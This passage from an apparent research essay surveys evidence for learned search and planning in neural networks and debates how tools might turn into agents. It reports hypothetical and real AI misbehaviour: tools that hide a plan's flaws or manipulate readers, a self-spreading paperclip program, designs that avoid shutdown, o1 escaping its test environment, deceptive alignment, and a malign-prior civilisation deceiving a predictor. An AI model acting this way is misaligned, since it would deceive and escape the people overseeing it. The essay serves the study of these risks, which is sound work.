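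In the same study, the training data strongly affected what the network learned. Selsam and colleagues trained the same kind of network on problems in which every unsatisfiable case contained one of three small contradictions. This version, NeuroUNSAT, reached 100% accuracy on new problems of the same kind, apparently by recognising the contradictions. The researchers saw no evidence that it had learned any general procedure. With a shortcut available, training produced a pattern detector instead of a search, which is consistent with the 2022 objection.

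*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later network that proposes values at each step, scores them and uses the scores to update its state. It outperformed the earlier neural approach on several kinds of SAT problem. But its designers built this cycle into the network, so its success doesn't show that training produces such a cycle when it isn't built in.

### Small networks on Sudoku and mazes

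More recent work applies repeated computation to other puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles that includes some that expert players consider exceptionally difficult. *Less is More* (2025) then tested a tiny network, with 7 million adjustable numbers, that repeatedly applies the same small block of computation. It solved 85.3% of the mazes in a test called Maze-Hard, where the network has to find the best path from start to goal on a 30 by 30 grid. According to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025), Maze-Hard has only 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing.

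Two papers from 2026 tested networks of this design again. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* reports 84.7% on the mazes and 84.1% on Sudoku-Extreme. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* reports 87.0% on the mazes but only 73% to 75% on a random sample of 2,000 Sudoku puzzles, depending on the version of the network. The maze result seems fairly stable across studies, while the Sudoku result varies more.

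The 2022 post expected that inner search might appear in randomised mazes, but high scores on such puzzles are only consistent with search and don't demonstrate it. A program can solve a maze without loops by blocking off dead ends one square at a time until only the route remains, without ever comparing two routes. Repeated deduction can fill in many Sudoku grids in a similar way. Selsam and colleagues believed that an earlier Sudoku network had learned a form of local search, but accuracy alone can't distinguish that from deduction. High scores also don't show whether any inner search has aims that differ from the training objective.

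The amount of computation such networks can use is also growing. NeuroSAT ran for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) concerns networks that repeat their computation far more times. Its tests include the same Sudoku and maze sets. The objection from limited computation assumes a small fixed number of steps, so it applies less well to a network that can keep going until it has an answer.

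### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a policy network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. Even so, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

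Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about the third move when it chooses the first.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that a different move became best. They then copied part of the network's internal state from the altered position into its computation on the original. Copying the state for the square where the third move would land greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to lowering that move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square was less than a third as strong, measured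 in log odds.

They also identified a single connection that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the strength of that connection to zero lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

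These results show that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult positions that it gets right. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they regarded as the mark of search. The network had also learned from moves that an earlier version chose with the help of a tree search. The selection criterion therefore rewarded it for reproducing the results of search, so this was a favourable case for look-ahead to appear.

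Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and reported evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. This is closer to search, and is evidence against the guess that such policy networks do not search. Cruz also found that the look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that planning appears in language models as they grow.

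A network may also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the methods of Jenner and colleagues to puzzles it calls "forgotten" to test whether the look-ahead itself had failed. It argues that learned priors, the network's general tendencies to favour some moves over others, override the look-ahead. If so, researchers who find a search inside a network still have to check how much it determines the output. A mismatch between the look-ahead and the chosen move does not mean that the look-ahead has a different aim from the rest of the network, since both the look-ahead and the priors may serve to find good moves.

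### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays the game well, although they gave it no model of what its moves would do and no planning procedure. The network runs several rounds of computation before each move and carries its internal state forward to the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) recounts that Guez and colleagues raised its success rate by 4.7% by giving it extra time to compute at the start. The paper also reports that many parts of the network directly represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, soon or further ahead.

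In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for planning inside such a network. They counted a system as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influenced its actions. They trained their network on 250 million moves on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes.

They first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state, the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and they became more accurate when the network had extra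 rounds to compute before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans directly. In levels designed with a short route and a long route, they altered the network's internal state to represent the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. They got the player to push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes. The represented routes therefore help to cause the network's behaviour.

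The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network drops a blocked route and adopts another. Still, the combined evidence for planning is stronger for this network than for any of the puzzle networks. Bush and colleagues also reported signs of planning in a different type of Sokoban network, a ResNet, which carries no internal state from one move to the next. This suggests that a network can plan without working memory, though working memory may help.

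Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the internal plan of a similar network predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks the player in circles at the start of a level, using these moves to gain more rounds of computation before it commits to a push.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training encourages this walking in circles because the extra computation helps to solve levels, so it need not be the beginning of a separate aim. Bush and colleagues changed the network's planned route but not the goal of the plan. Neither study shows an aim that departs from the selection criterion. Planning is also much less surprising in Sokoban than in digit reading or SAT problems, because Sokoban rewards a network for choosing a series of actions.

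### Evolved programs that search

Researchers can read a program written by an evolutionary search, whereas they have to infer what a neural network computes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to run such a search. Engineers supply instructions, a first program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into a pool for further modification.

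In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. Each evolved program gets a fixed amount of time to search for a good mathematical object, rather than writing one down directly, and its score depends on the best one it finds. The language models, which use a lot of compute, do their work once, and the resulting program can then search many times using little compute. The run-time model divides the work in the same way, into the effort of finding a searcher, f(x), and the searcher's own effort, x.

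These programs do search, but Hubinger and colleagues reserved "mesa-optimisation" for optimisation that appears because it helps with some other task. They used "meta-optimisation" where the task itself is to optimise, as it is in search mode. Search mode shows that a search process can find good optimisers when people ask for them. This is a weaker result than NeuroSAT, where nobody asked for search.

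*AutoNovo* (2026) reports a similar outcome in the design of DNA and RNA sequences. Its program search returned a family of optimisers that use gradients to guide changes to a sequence, keep the best sequence so far and restart when progress slows. All the programs with the best average results descended from FastSeqProp, an existing gradient-based design method. This fits the point about reachability, since the search started from a working optimiser and didn't have to assemble one from parts that are useless on their own.

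The programs in *AutoNovo* also show how an optimiser's objective can differ from the criterion used to select it. They improve a sequence according to one predictive model of how DNA behaves, and in some tests a second model grades the result. One program achieved the best average score under a grading model that neither it nor the program search had used. In other cases, the second model's grades guided the choice of programs, while the programs themselves optimised the first model's score. This difference was deliberate, and the programs are optimisers rather than agents because they only propose sequences. Where the two models disagree, such a program would still keep improving the first score even if the second fell.

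## Designs, plans and programs that act once they are used

A DNA sequence proposed by one of *AutoNovo*'s optimisers does nothing until a laboratory makes it. This suggests that people could use a powerful search safely by having it return a fixed object, such as a design, a plan or the text of a program, and then deciding whether to use that object.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the term "tool AI" for a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then displays the result. An agent makes the same kind of calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. He thought programmers could keep the calculation separate from the action even in a very capable AI. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent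 AIs* traces the idea to 2011 and quotes his account.

### Bostrom's two places for trouble

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered software that searches until it finds a solution that meets a given formal criterion of success. He thought that either the solution or running the search could cause trouble.

A solution may meet the criterion in a way that nobody intended. It can then do the same damage whether software carries it out directly or a person follows the plan or builds the device. For example, if a hospital asks for a plan that reduces deaths on its wards, sending the sickest patients home would meet the criterion. A manager would notice this flaw at once, but might well miss a similar one in a plan with 4,000 steps, half of them involving unfamiliar chemistry.

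Asking for a list of options doesn't remove the problem. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post, imagines a superintelligent tool whose list consists largely of ways to kill or lobotomise people and may include no acceptable solutions. The post considers even this list useful, because people could correct the tool and ask again. But people depend on the tool's description of each option. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Stuart Armstrong with the point that a summary might omit a plan's main drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

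How likely that is depends on what the search scores. If it scores plans by how well they would work if followed, making a plan appealing or hiding its flaws doesn't raise its score. If it scores texts by the outcomes of people reading them, persuasive wording does raise the score. Such a system chooses its outputs for their effects on readers, so it is already an agent.

Bostrom also worried that software that plans its own search might acquire computers and remove people who could interrupt it. Such software might select plans by their probability of finding a solution in the time allowed, and both steps would raise that probability.

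Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting doesn't obviously prevent this. The software displays its final answer without acting on it, but it carries out its search plans immediately because they are part of the calculation. Bostrom concluded that it would be better to design such a system as an agent from the start, so programmers could more easily see which criteria determine its output.

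### From solving problems to steering the world

Skalse objected that Bostrom leaves out the step from managing a computation to acting on the world, and more power doesn't supply that step. A better linear program solver finds the workshop's solution of 20 chairs and 10 tables sooner. It still only selects which corner to check next in the region that the limits allow, and those choices don't include buying a computer.

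Some replies to *Two senses of “optimizer”* explain this step more fully than others. The commenter who thought that every solver already optimises its environment said that a solver could become dangerous through unintended side effects or a gradual widening of its job. In this view, every computation affects the world outside it, and only the size of the effect varies. The reply describes a possibility but not a mechanism, because it includes nothing that would select for side effects that push the world in a particular direction.

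Another commenter described software that could do the selecting. Suppose it searches possible programs for the one that will deliver an answer soonest, and then runs that program. One of these programs might make the computer's circuits emit radio waves, reach a nearby wireless router, break into a bank account and order faster hardware. If the software predicts that the answer would arrive sooner this way, it selects that program. This can happen because the criterion counts elapsed time, which events outside the computer can change. The commenter suggested replacing elapsed time with a fixed function that estimates speed, much as computer scientists count a program's steps, so that new hardware would no longer improve the score.

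A criterion that counts money has the same weakness. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, imagined a machine with two modules, each useful for a different type of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of one type as cheaply as possible. The machine sells the module it doesn't need to lower the total cost, so the owner can't use it to solve the other type of problem the next day.

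Skalse answered the radio example by pointing out that a superintelligent system may contain a search algorithm that is not superintelligent and has no access to the rest of the system's information about the world. The commenter replied that the selected program could build its own model of the world, using its hardware as crude sensors. That may be possible, but the search algorithm would still have to predict the program's success before choosing it, which would be hard without any information about routers or banks.

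Hubinger agreed with Skalse that a solver won't generally turn itself into an agent. But he pointed out that a training procedure such as gradient descent can turn it into one from outside, so the same system might be only a solver early in training and an agent later. Skalse accepted this. Training certainly changes what a system does, but Hubinger's point still needs a reason why the selection criterion would favour this change. There is such a reason in Sokoban, which rewards a good series of moves, but not in a test of linear programs. His point also doesn't repair Bostrom's argument about a search in progress, unless something is modifying the software while it searches.

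Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in which a system has no obvious reward for acting. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by filling in hidden parts of a data file. His post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* supposes that someone, by accident or on purpose, puts such a system where its outputs affect what happens next. If the system models these effects, it may start to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions. For example, a trusted forecaster could name almost any book as next month's bestseller and be right, because shops would order it.

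In his reply to Skalse, Byrnes extended this to a system that nobody meant to connect to anything. The system might work out what it is, guess that its operations can alter its data through an unplanned route such as radio signals, and begin to choose predictions based on their later effects.

The mechanism described in this reply has a weak step. If training scores each prediction only on its own accuracy, an answer gains nothing by making later predictions easier. Byrnes had made this argument himself a few weeks earlier, but he came to think it might not be enough, because a system often predicts the next item by recognising the larger situation. For example, someone who realises a commercial break is starting can predict the next frame on the television, but has also implicitly predicted the next few minutes. Byrnes thought some plausible rules of thumb for prediction could then lead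 a system to choose answers for their later effects. He labelled the post as brainstorming and said he was not very confident.

The example with elapsed time explains most clearly how a search could begin to steer its surroundings. This could happen only if the score depends on something outside the computer and the search can find and use a way to change it. Skalse's objection holds for the workshop's solver, which meets neither condition.

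Some trained systems find unexpected ways to finish a task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, describes how OpenAI's language model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This resembles Bostrom's story in that o1 used means its testers hadn't planned for. But o1 was already taking actions on a computer to reach a goal, so this isn't an example of a system that only gives answers turning into one that acts.

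### When the best answer is an agent

In the debate about Skalse's post, a commenter also suggested the example of a SAT solver that is given a very large formula describing how the world works and looks for actions that would achieve some goal. When asked about a solver that finds the plan but doesn't execute it, the commenter was inclined to call it a mere solver. This seems right, but a harmless solver can still return a harmful plan, and the plan may involve setting up an agent.

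*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool's plans will often create an agent when carried out. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan that stays within their resources. Those resources include the tool, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan might then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not say so openly. It could involve copying the software into another system, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

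A commenter replied that a tool waits for a request, answers it and stops. Google Maps, for example, gives directions to the place the user asked for. The post's author answered that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still have suggested one that creates an agent. The author was confident that this would happen in a simple example with one tool design and one agent design, but left open how far the example applies to real systems. The author also claimed that the tool would be "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent. This doesn't follow, because a plan can score highly without the tool being motivated to make people adopt it.

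*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a forum post from 2022, turns this argument into a story about a language model with excellent intuition but none of the usual features of a dangerous agent. The model has no wants and no memory between queries. It can't do reasoning that would take a person more than about ten seconds, and it has no information about the particular machine it runs on.

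The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner then asks for a better way. This time the model replies with a short program, which does three things when someone runs it:

1. It asks a language model for a list of ways to get paperclips.
2. For each idea on the list, it asks the language model for code that would carry the idea out.
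3. It runs each piece of code.

The model can write this without a hidden aim. It only has to recognise that language models can turn simple ideas into working code, and that a helpful assistant would know this. It invents the command for calling a language model because it has no access to the real one.

The owner reads the program and decides not to run it, so nothing happens. The post then describes what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But one query might have returned the observation that all these attempts lack coordination. The next piece of code could then measure the remaining time and pass it to later queries. Another could rebuild the original program with improvements. Copies would spread to other computers in the cluster, until one group began to store its results in a database, detected that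 it was better organised than the rest and shut them down. The language model would be no cleverer than before, but the programs around it would have become an agent that pursues paperclips.

The author concludes that the danger comes from a model being very good at finding effective answers, because agents are among the most effective answers. Banning one kind of answer may not help much. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. If the owner asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the best advice might involve inventing a technology that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

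A model could easily write the story's short program, since it contains only a few lines and uses tools the model has read about. At first the program is barely an agent, because it tries each idea without checking what the previous ones achieved. Its growth into a coordinated system is much more speculative, because many pieces of code would have to work and the language model would have to give far better answers than any it saw in training. The author admits that nothing in training selected for answers of that quality.

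Training on text could also lead to such programs. A model that predicts what a document contains will predict an AI's words if an AI seems likely to have written it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore treats predicting malign AIs as a risk, and proposes careful prompting so that the model predicts humans instead. It still considers predictors the easiest known case for making a system's internal aims match its training objective. These claims are compatible because even a predictor without aims of its own can output a plan that reflects the aims of whoever it is predicting.

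The paperclip story also supports the case for tools, because the owner could decline to run the program. A model with no aims doesn't argue or look for another way to get the program run, whereas an agent might. But this protection lasts only while people read what they run. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people check a tool's output less as they come to trust it, and that competition also pushes them to check less. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, and removing the reviewer is then the most valuable improvement left. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because their users want it.

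### The control question in the Game of Life

A program is an obvious candidate for something that acts when people use it, but a pattern of dots can raise the same problem. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other cells are off at the next step.

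Suppose a search has to find a starting pattern on an empty grid. If the grid must show a vertical bar of three cells now, the answer is a vertical bar. If it must show one after 1,001 steps, a horizontal bar works, because a bar of three cells switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. Both answers are fixed patterns of three cells, but to find the second, the search has to run the rules forward or use the fact that the bar alternates.

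Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked a much harder version of this question. The grid is enormous, and the designer chooses only the starting cells in one corner, which covers less than a trillionth of the area. The other cells start at random, and the designer doesn't see them. Is there a corner pattern that will make the whole grid look like a smiley face after a set number of steps?

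No pattern can succeed against every possible background, because the opposite corner might contain the same pattern turned upside down, with nothing in between. The grid would then look the same after a half-turn at every later step, so it could never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Flint therefore asked for a pattern that works against at least 99% of backgrounds.

One way to succeed might be to build an AI in the corner. People have made logic gates and computers out of Life patterns, so a pattern could in principle run a program that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses and acts on them. Flint conjectured, but did not prove, that any pattern that controls a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like".

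The comments under the post give some reasons to doubt it. Oscar Cunningham explained that a random region soon settles into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that stay still or repeat. He also estimated whether rival agents would appear there by chance. A given pattern of n cells has a probability of 1/2ⁿ of appearing at any one place, so a random grid of A cells should contain at least one copy if

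n < log₂ A

For a grid of 10¹²⁰ cells, this limit is about 398 cells, or roughly a 20 by 20 square, which is almost certainly too small for anything clever. The corner pattern would therefore encounter ash rather than opponents, and ash is much the same everywhere. Another commenter argued that if any method can clear the ash, one method should work across the whole grid. The designer could write that method into the pattern in advance, so the pattern would need very little intelligence, even if finding the method took a great deal.

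Nobody knew of such a method when the post appeared. Cunningham had fired gliders, which are small patterns that travel diagonally, along 20 adjacent lanes into a field of ash, hoping the collisions would remove more ash than they created, but they didn't clear the path he wanted. Another commenter, Dave Greene, reported that by October 2021 new experiments had made a reliable clearing mechanism look much more likely, though not certain. If one exists, a pattern that can hardly be called an agent may be able to control Life.

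Flint replied that he would then want to know what makes the real universe different, since rearranging it from a small beginning still seems to require something like an AI. Christiano had pointed out one difference in the comments. Real physics is reversible, so different starting states can never lead to the same later state, and no device can bring most starting states to one chosen result. In Life, many starting states can lead to the same result, so clearing up a mess may be much easier.

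The dispute resembles the choice in the run-time model between tuning a solution in advance and having it do its own search. If every patch of ash needs the same treatment, the designer can do the work beforehand. If the surroundings contain many different obstacles, or rivals that respond, a pattern that can work out what to do has a large advantage. In both cases, the search for a pattern returns a fixed arrangement of cells.

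The classifier post's argument therefore gives no reassurance here, even though a starting pattern looks as static as a bridge drawing, because it covers only tasks that don't depend on modelling events through time. This criterion is about the state of the grid many steps later. The criterion matters in the same way when designing a warehouse robot. In a search for the lightest frame that can hold 200 kilograms, being an agent gives a design little advantage. But a search for the robot that will deliver the most parcels in its first year, in whatever warehouse buys it, favours designs that can deal with blocked aisles and careless staff. It also favours designs that avoid being switched off, if time switched off means fewer parcels.

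A long delay doesn't always have this effect. If an engineer scores bridges by whether they will still stand in 100 years, a plain steel arch could score very well without responding to anything. The risk rises when the object can act and when different circumstances call for different actions.

Scoring a design by its later effects may also require running it, in a simulator or on a test machine. An agent inside a candidate would then be active before anyone decides to use the design. A commenter on *Two senses of “optimizer”* noted that this can happen even in a brute-force search whose objective doesn't concern the outside world. In a simulation of the Game of Life, the candidate should affect only the cells of the grid. A candidate program on a test machine with an internet connection could affect much more, and reviewing the winning design afterwards would be too late to prevent this.

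## Estimating the chance from program length and from counts of solutions

How carefully engineers need to isolate candidates during testing depends partly on how likely a candidate is to contain a misaligned subagent. If 900 of 1,000 good digit readers contain one, the classifier post's assumption that the search is equally likely to return each reader gives a 90% chance. If the search is instead a million times less likely to return each of those 900 than each of the other 100, the chance is about one in 111,000.

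The counts are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on how much weight each candidate gets. A measure is a rule for assigning these weights. Researchers have used several:

- They can give equal weight to every function, meaning every complete assignment of outputs to inputs.
- They can give more weight to functions that a short program can compute.
- They can imagine setting a neural network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, at random, and weight each function by how often it would come up.
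- They can train many networks from random starting points and count how often each function results.

Training many networks is the only way to measure what a real search does. The other measures are proxies, useful only to the extent that they resemble the search.

### What extra program length costs

A simplicity prior gives a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a program that runs a misaligned agent reads digits as well as the shortest program that reads them directly, but is c bits longer. Its weight is 2^(−c) times the direct program's weight. If c is 20, this ratio is about one in a million, and if c is 100, it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. These values of c are only illustrations, since nobody knows c for a realistic task.

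It is tempting to treat 2^(−c) as the probability of getting a misaligned subagent, but it is only a lower limit. All the solutions with misaligned subagents together weigh at least as much as any one of them, so

(total weight of solutions with misaligned subagents) ÷ (weight of the direct program) ≥ 2^(−c)

There is no corresponding upper limit. Suppose the agent's program has 4,997 bits of general machinery, followed by 23 bits that specify its aim. Suppose also that an agent with almost any aim would label digits correctly to stay in use. Each version is 5,020 bits long and has about a millionth of the direct program's weight. But there are 2²³ versions, more than 8 million, and together they outweigh the direct program by 8 to 1. The length of the aim doesn't affect the total weight, because each extra bit halves the weight of each version and doubles the number of versions.

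The direct program also has variants, such as one with an idle counter, so a fair comparison needs totals for both direct and misaligned programs. Setting an upper limit on the misaligned total would require ruling out many short programs, including kinds nobody has thought of. No general method can do this, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary task.

The odds favour the agent if its description is shorter. An agent that is 10 bits shorter than the direct program has 1,024 times the direct program's weight. In these terms, Hubinger and the classifier post's author disagreed about whether c is positive or negative. Hubinger's point that a program can always hand its task to an agent shows only that c is finite, and it could still be enormous.

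The value of c also depends on the programming language. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu noted that the rules of Conway's Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes in different languages. The largest gap is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, so the same rules can have 2⁷²⁰ times more weight in one language than in another. The gap between two general-purpose languages can't be much larger than the length of a program that translates between them. But this program can easily be longer than 100 bits, so a change of language could turn a heavy penalty on agents into an advantage.

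### Short programs that could contain reasoners

A program can produce an agent without describing one. Christiano used this fact in his essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) to argue that even an ideal method of prediction could give a lot of weight to agents with their own aims.

The ideal method is Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that prints a string of symbols and gives each a weight according to its length. The universal prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. Suppose the programs that print 01010 have a total weight of 0.003, and those that print 01011 have 0.001. Someone who has seen 0101 would then give the next digit a 75% chance of being 0. No computer can carry out the full method, but researchers use it as a theoretical model. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*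 (2025), for example, is part of an effort to understand why learning machines favour simple answers.

Christiano's argument, with the details that Xu later added, has six steps:

1. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so even a program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years can have a high weight.
2. Some universes have very short rules, as the Game of Life does. Some of these may produce life, and eventually civilisations with aims.
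3. A civilisation might discover that its physics amounts to a short program. It could infer that anyone who predicts with the universal prior gives some weight to whatever that program prints.
4. The civilisation could work out which parts of its universe such a program might read as its output, and take control of some of them.
5. There it could write out the same data that a predictor in another universe is observing. Its program would then continue to fit the predictor's observations.
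6. When the predictor faced an important decision, the civilisation could write a false continuation that served its own aims.

The civilisation would be a misaligned subagent inside a program that had predicted perfectly until then. Whether this matters depends on how long that program is compared with one that explains the data directly. Suppose the data come from a robot's camera. The direct program has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the camera's location, and picking out one camera in a universe takes many bits. The civilisation's program has to specify its own universe and the place to read from. It also loses weight if the civilisation copies data for many different predictors, because only some of its output will match this camera.

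Xu thought the civilisation could reduce this loss by ignoring most possible predictors. He guessed that only one universe in a million to one in a billion would use a version of the prior that favoured the civilisation, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 would be important. Concentrating on these cases would gain the civilisation about 30 to 40 bits. Xu also estimated that a program for a universe with such a civilisation might take 10 to 1,000 bytes. He compared this with the megabyte or more needed to identify a predictor using the universal prior for an important decision. These are rough guesses, as he acknowledged, and the conclusion depends on differences much smaller than the gap between a kilobyte and a megabyte.

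### Objections to the universal prior argument

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then lies must be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because it has to specify when to start lying. Xu replied that the lie doesn't have to be written into the program, because the program specifies a universe and the civilisation that develops there decides to lie. This is a good reply, but the program still has to be about as short as one that makes the predictions directly.

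Michael Cohen, then a researcher at Oxford, raised a harder problem in his *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* (2021). He pictured each program as a machine that calculates on work tapes and prints on an output tape that it can never read. A simulated civilisation exists on the work tapes, so it cannot learn from observation how its actions affect the output. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 instructions, each of which might print 0, 1 or nothing. The civilisation would face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁸, with no evidence to favour any of them.

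Cohen thought that the only useful thing such a civilisation could infer from still being simulated was that its output had probably matched real data so far. Its best policy would then be to change nothing.

Christiano replied in the comments that the direct program faces a similar problem, because very few rules for printing output read a particular camera on Earth. A civilisation could improve its chances by using many channels at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter, high-energy physics experiments or a quadrillion cameras. Christiano thought that more output rules would probably read something the civilisation controlled than would read the original camera. He called this conclusion tentative because the civilisation would come later in history, in a world with many more things to read.

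They also disagreed about how much the attempt would reduce the weight of the civilisation's program. Christiano noted that if a civilisation decides at random whether to try, with only a 1% chance of trying, the weight falls by about 7 bits. Cohen objected that sensible agents don't choose their aims or beliefs by chance, and that the story requires several such choices. Each choice may take only a few bits, but Cohen thought that together they meant the civilisation's own reasoning contributed almost nothing to the outcome. Calculating the total number of bits on each side would settle the question, but neither of them did so.

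Another problem is that nobody can compute the universal prior. The forum writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024) that reasoners inside a program can't compute it either, and can't exactly simulate anyone who does. A commenter replied that understanding a predictor well enough to influence it might take a civilisation much less computing power than reproducing all its calculations. This seems possible, since people can often predict roughly what a complicated program will do without running it, but it doesn't show that the civilisation could copy the data accurately enough.

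In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes more seriously an argument he had initially rejected. He had thought that if the universal prior gives weight to simulated civilisations, people should too. He changed his mind partly because Solomonoff induction does not assume that something inside the universe is computing its predictions. People know that anyone making predictions is part of the world, so they need little evidence that their observations come from a brain or a robot rather than the inside of a star. Solomonoff induction needs extra bits to encode this information, but a civilisation that targets only decision makers supplies much of it without those bits.

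Wyeth still guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The civilisation would need a lot of computing power, a strong desire to influence other universes, and a simple universe in which life evolves fairly quickly. If there were several such civilisations, they might also have to coordinate. Each time a predictor got through an important decision without interference, the hypothesis that someone was about to interfere would lose weight.

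Some comments under Wyeth's post discuss a practical version of the predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. One commenter pointed out that this version's total error can exceed an efficient program's by at most about the length of that program in bits. If the program is 5,000 bits long, the predictor can make at most about 5,000 bits of extra error over all the data it ever receives.

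Another commenter replied that a misaligned subagent can predict correctly almost all the time and save its errors for moments when they matter. A predictor that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million makes an error of about 20 bits. The limit therefore allows about 250 such errors and does not restrict when they occur.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thought that Solomonoff induction wasn't essential and that a more general argument could replace this part. Even if he is right, a search would still have to reach programs that contain such reasoners. Gradient descent on a network with limited time and memory can't simulate a universe. Schmidhuber (2002) had already proposed a measure that accounts for the time needed to compute data, and such a measure would greatly reduce the weight of long simulations.

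### Why Cohen expects imitation learners to imitate

Cohen later considered systems trained to predict what a person would do next. In the draft essay *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, he argued that such a system, if advanced enough, would very probably not kill everyone, because no person has ever done so and a system that did would be a very poor imitation.

Cohen compared two explanations that an imitation learner might consider for its data. Either simulated beings chose an important world that they could exploit and copied data from it, or the data came from an important world that someone could exploit. He thought the second explanation would be much shorter and therefore have more weight. Anything the beings gain by concentrating on important worlds is also available to a program that samples important worlds directly.

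When Cohen made a similar point in 2021, Christiano replied that a program needs extra bits to run one machine inside another. Cohen answered that a civilisation would have a similar overhead if it did the same thing. This is plausible, though neither side measured the overheads.

Cohen also criticised Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment, in which a trained system has an aim of its own but gives the answers its trainers want so that they don't change it. Such a system has to believe that its answers affect its training. But an imitation learner's data only record what people did in various situations, not what happened because of the learner's answers. Cohen pointed out that a compression program used on the same data would be wrong to conclude that it was a neural network undergoing training. The data alone therefore don't support this belief, which Cohen expected to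 lengthen a deceptive solution.

Cohen also thought that training would tend to remove the deceptive part. During training, that part would have to decide to imitate the person every time. A fixed number in the network could replace that decision and work equally well, and training could then use the freed machinery to improve predictions. He was less confident about this argument because it depends on how the network is built, and some networks use the same machinery for different tasks.

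Cohen's arguments are strongest when the training data contain only people's actions. A large collection of text can include descriptions of neural networks and how people train them, so a system could learn about training without observing the effects of its own answers. It would still have to apply this knowledge to itself. If developers also reward a system for the results of its actions, its data include consequences, and Cohen's argument about missing evidence no longer applies in the same way. He also argues that the deceptive solution is much more complex, but he does not estimate c.

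### Counting possible aims

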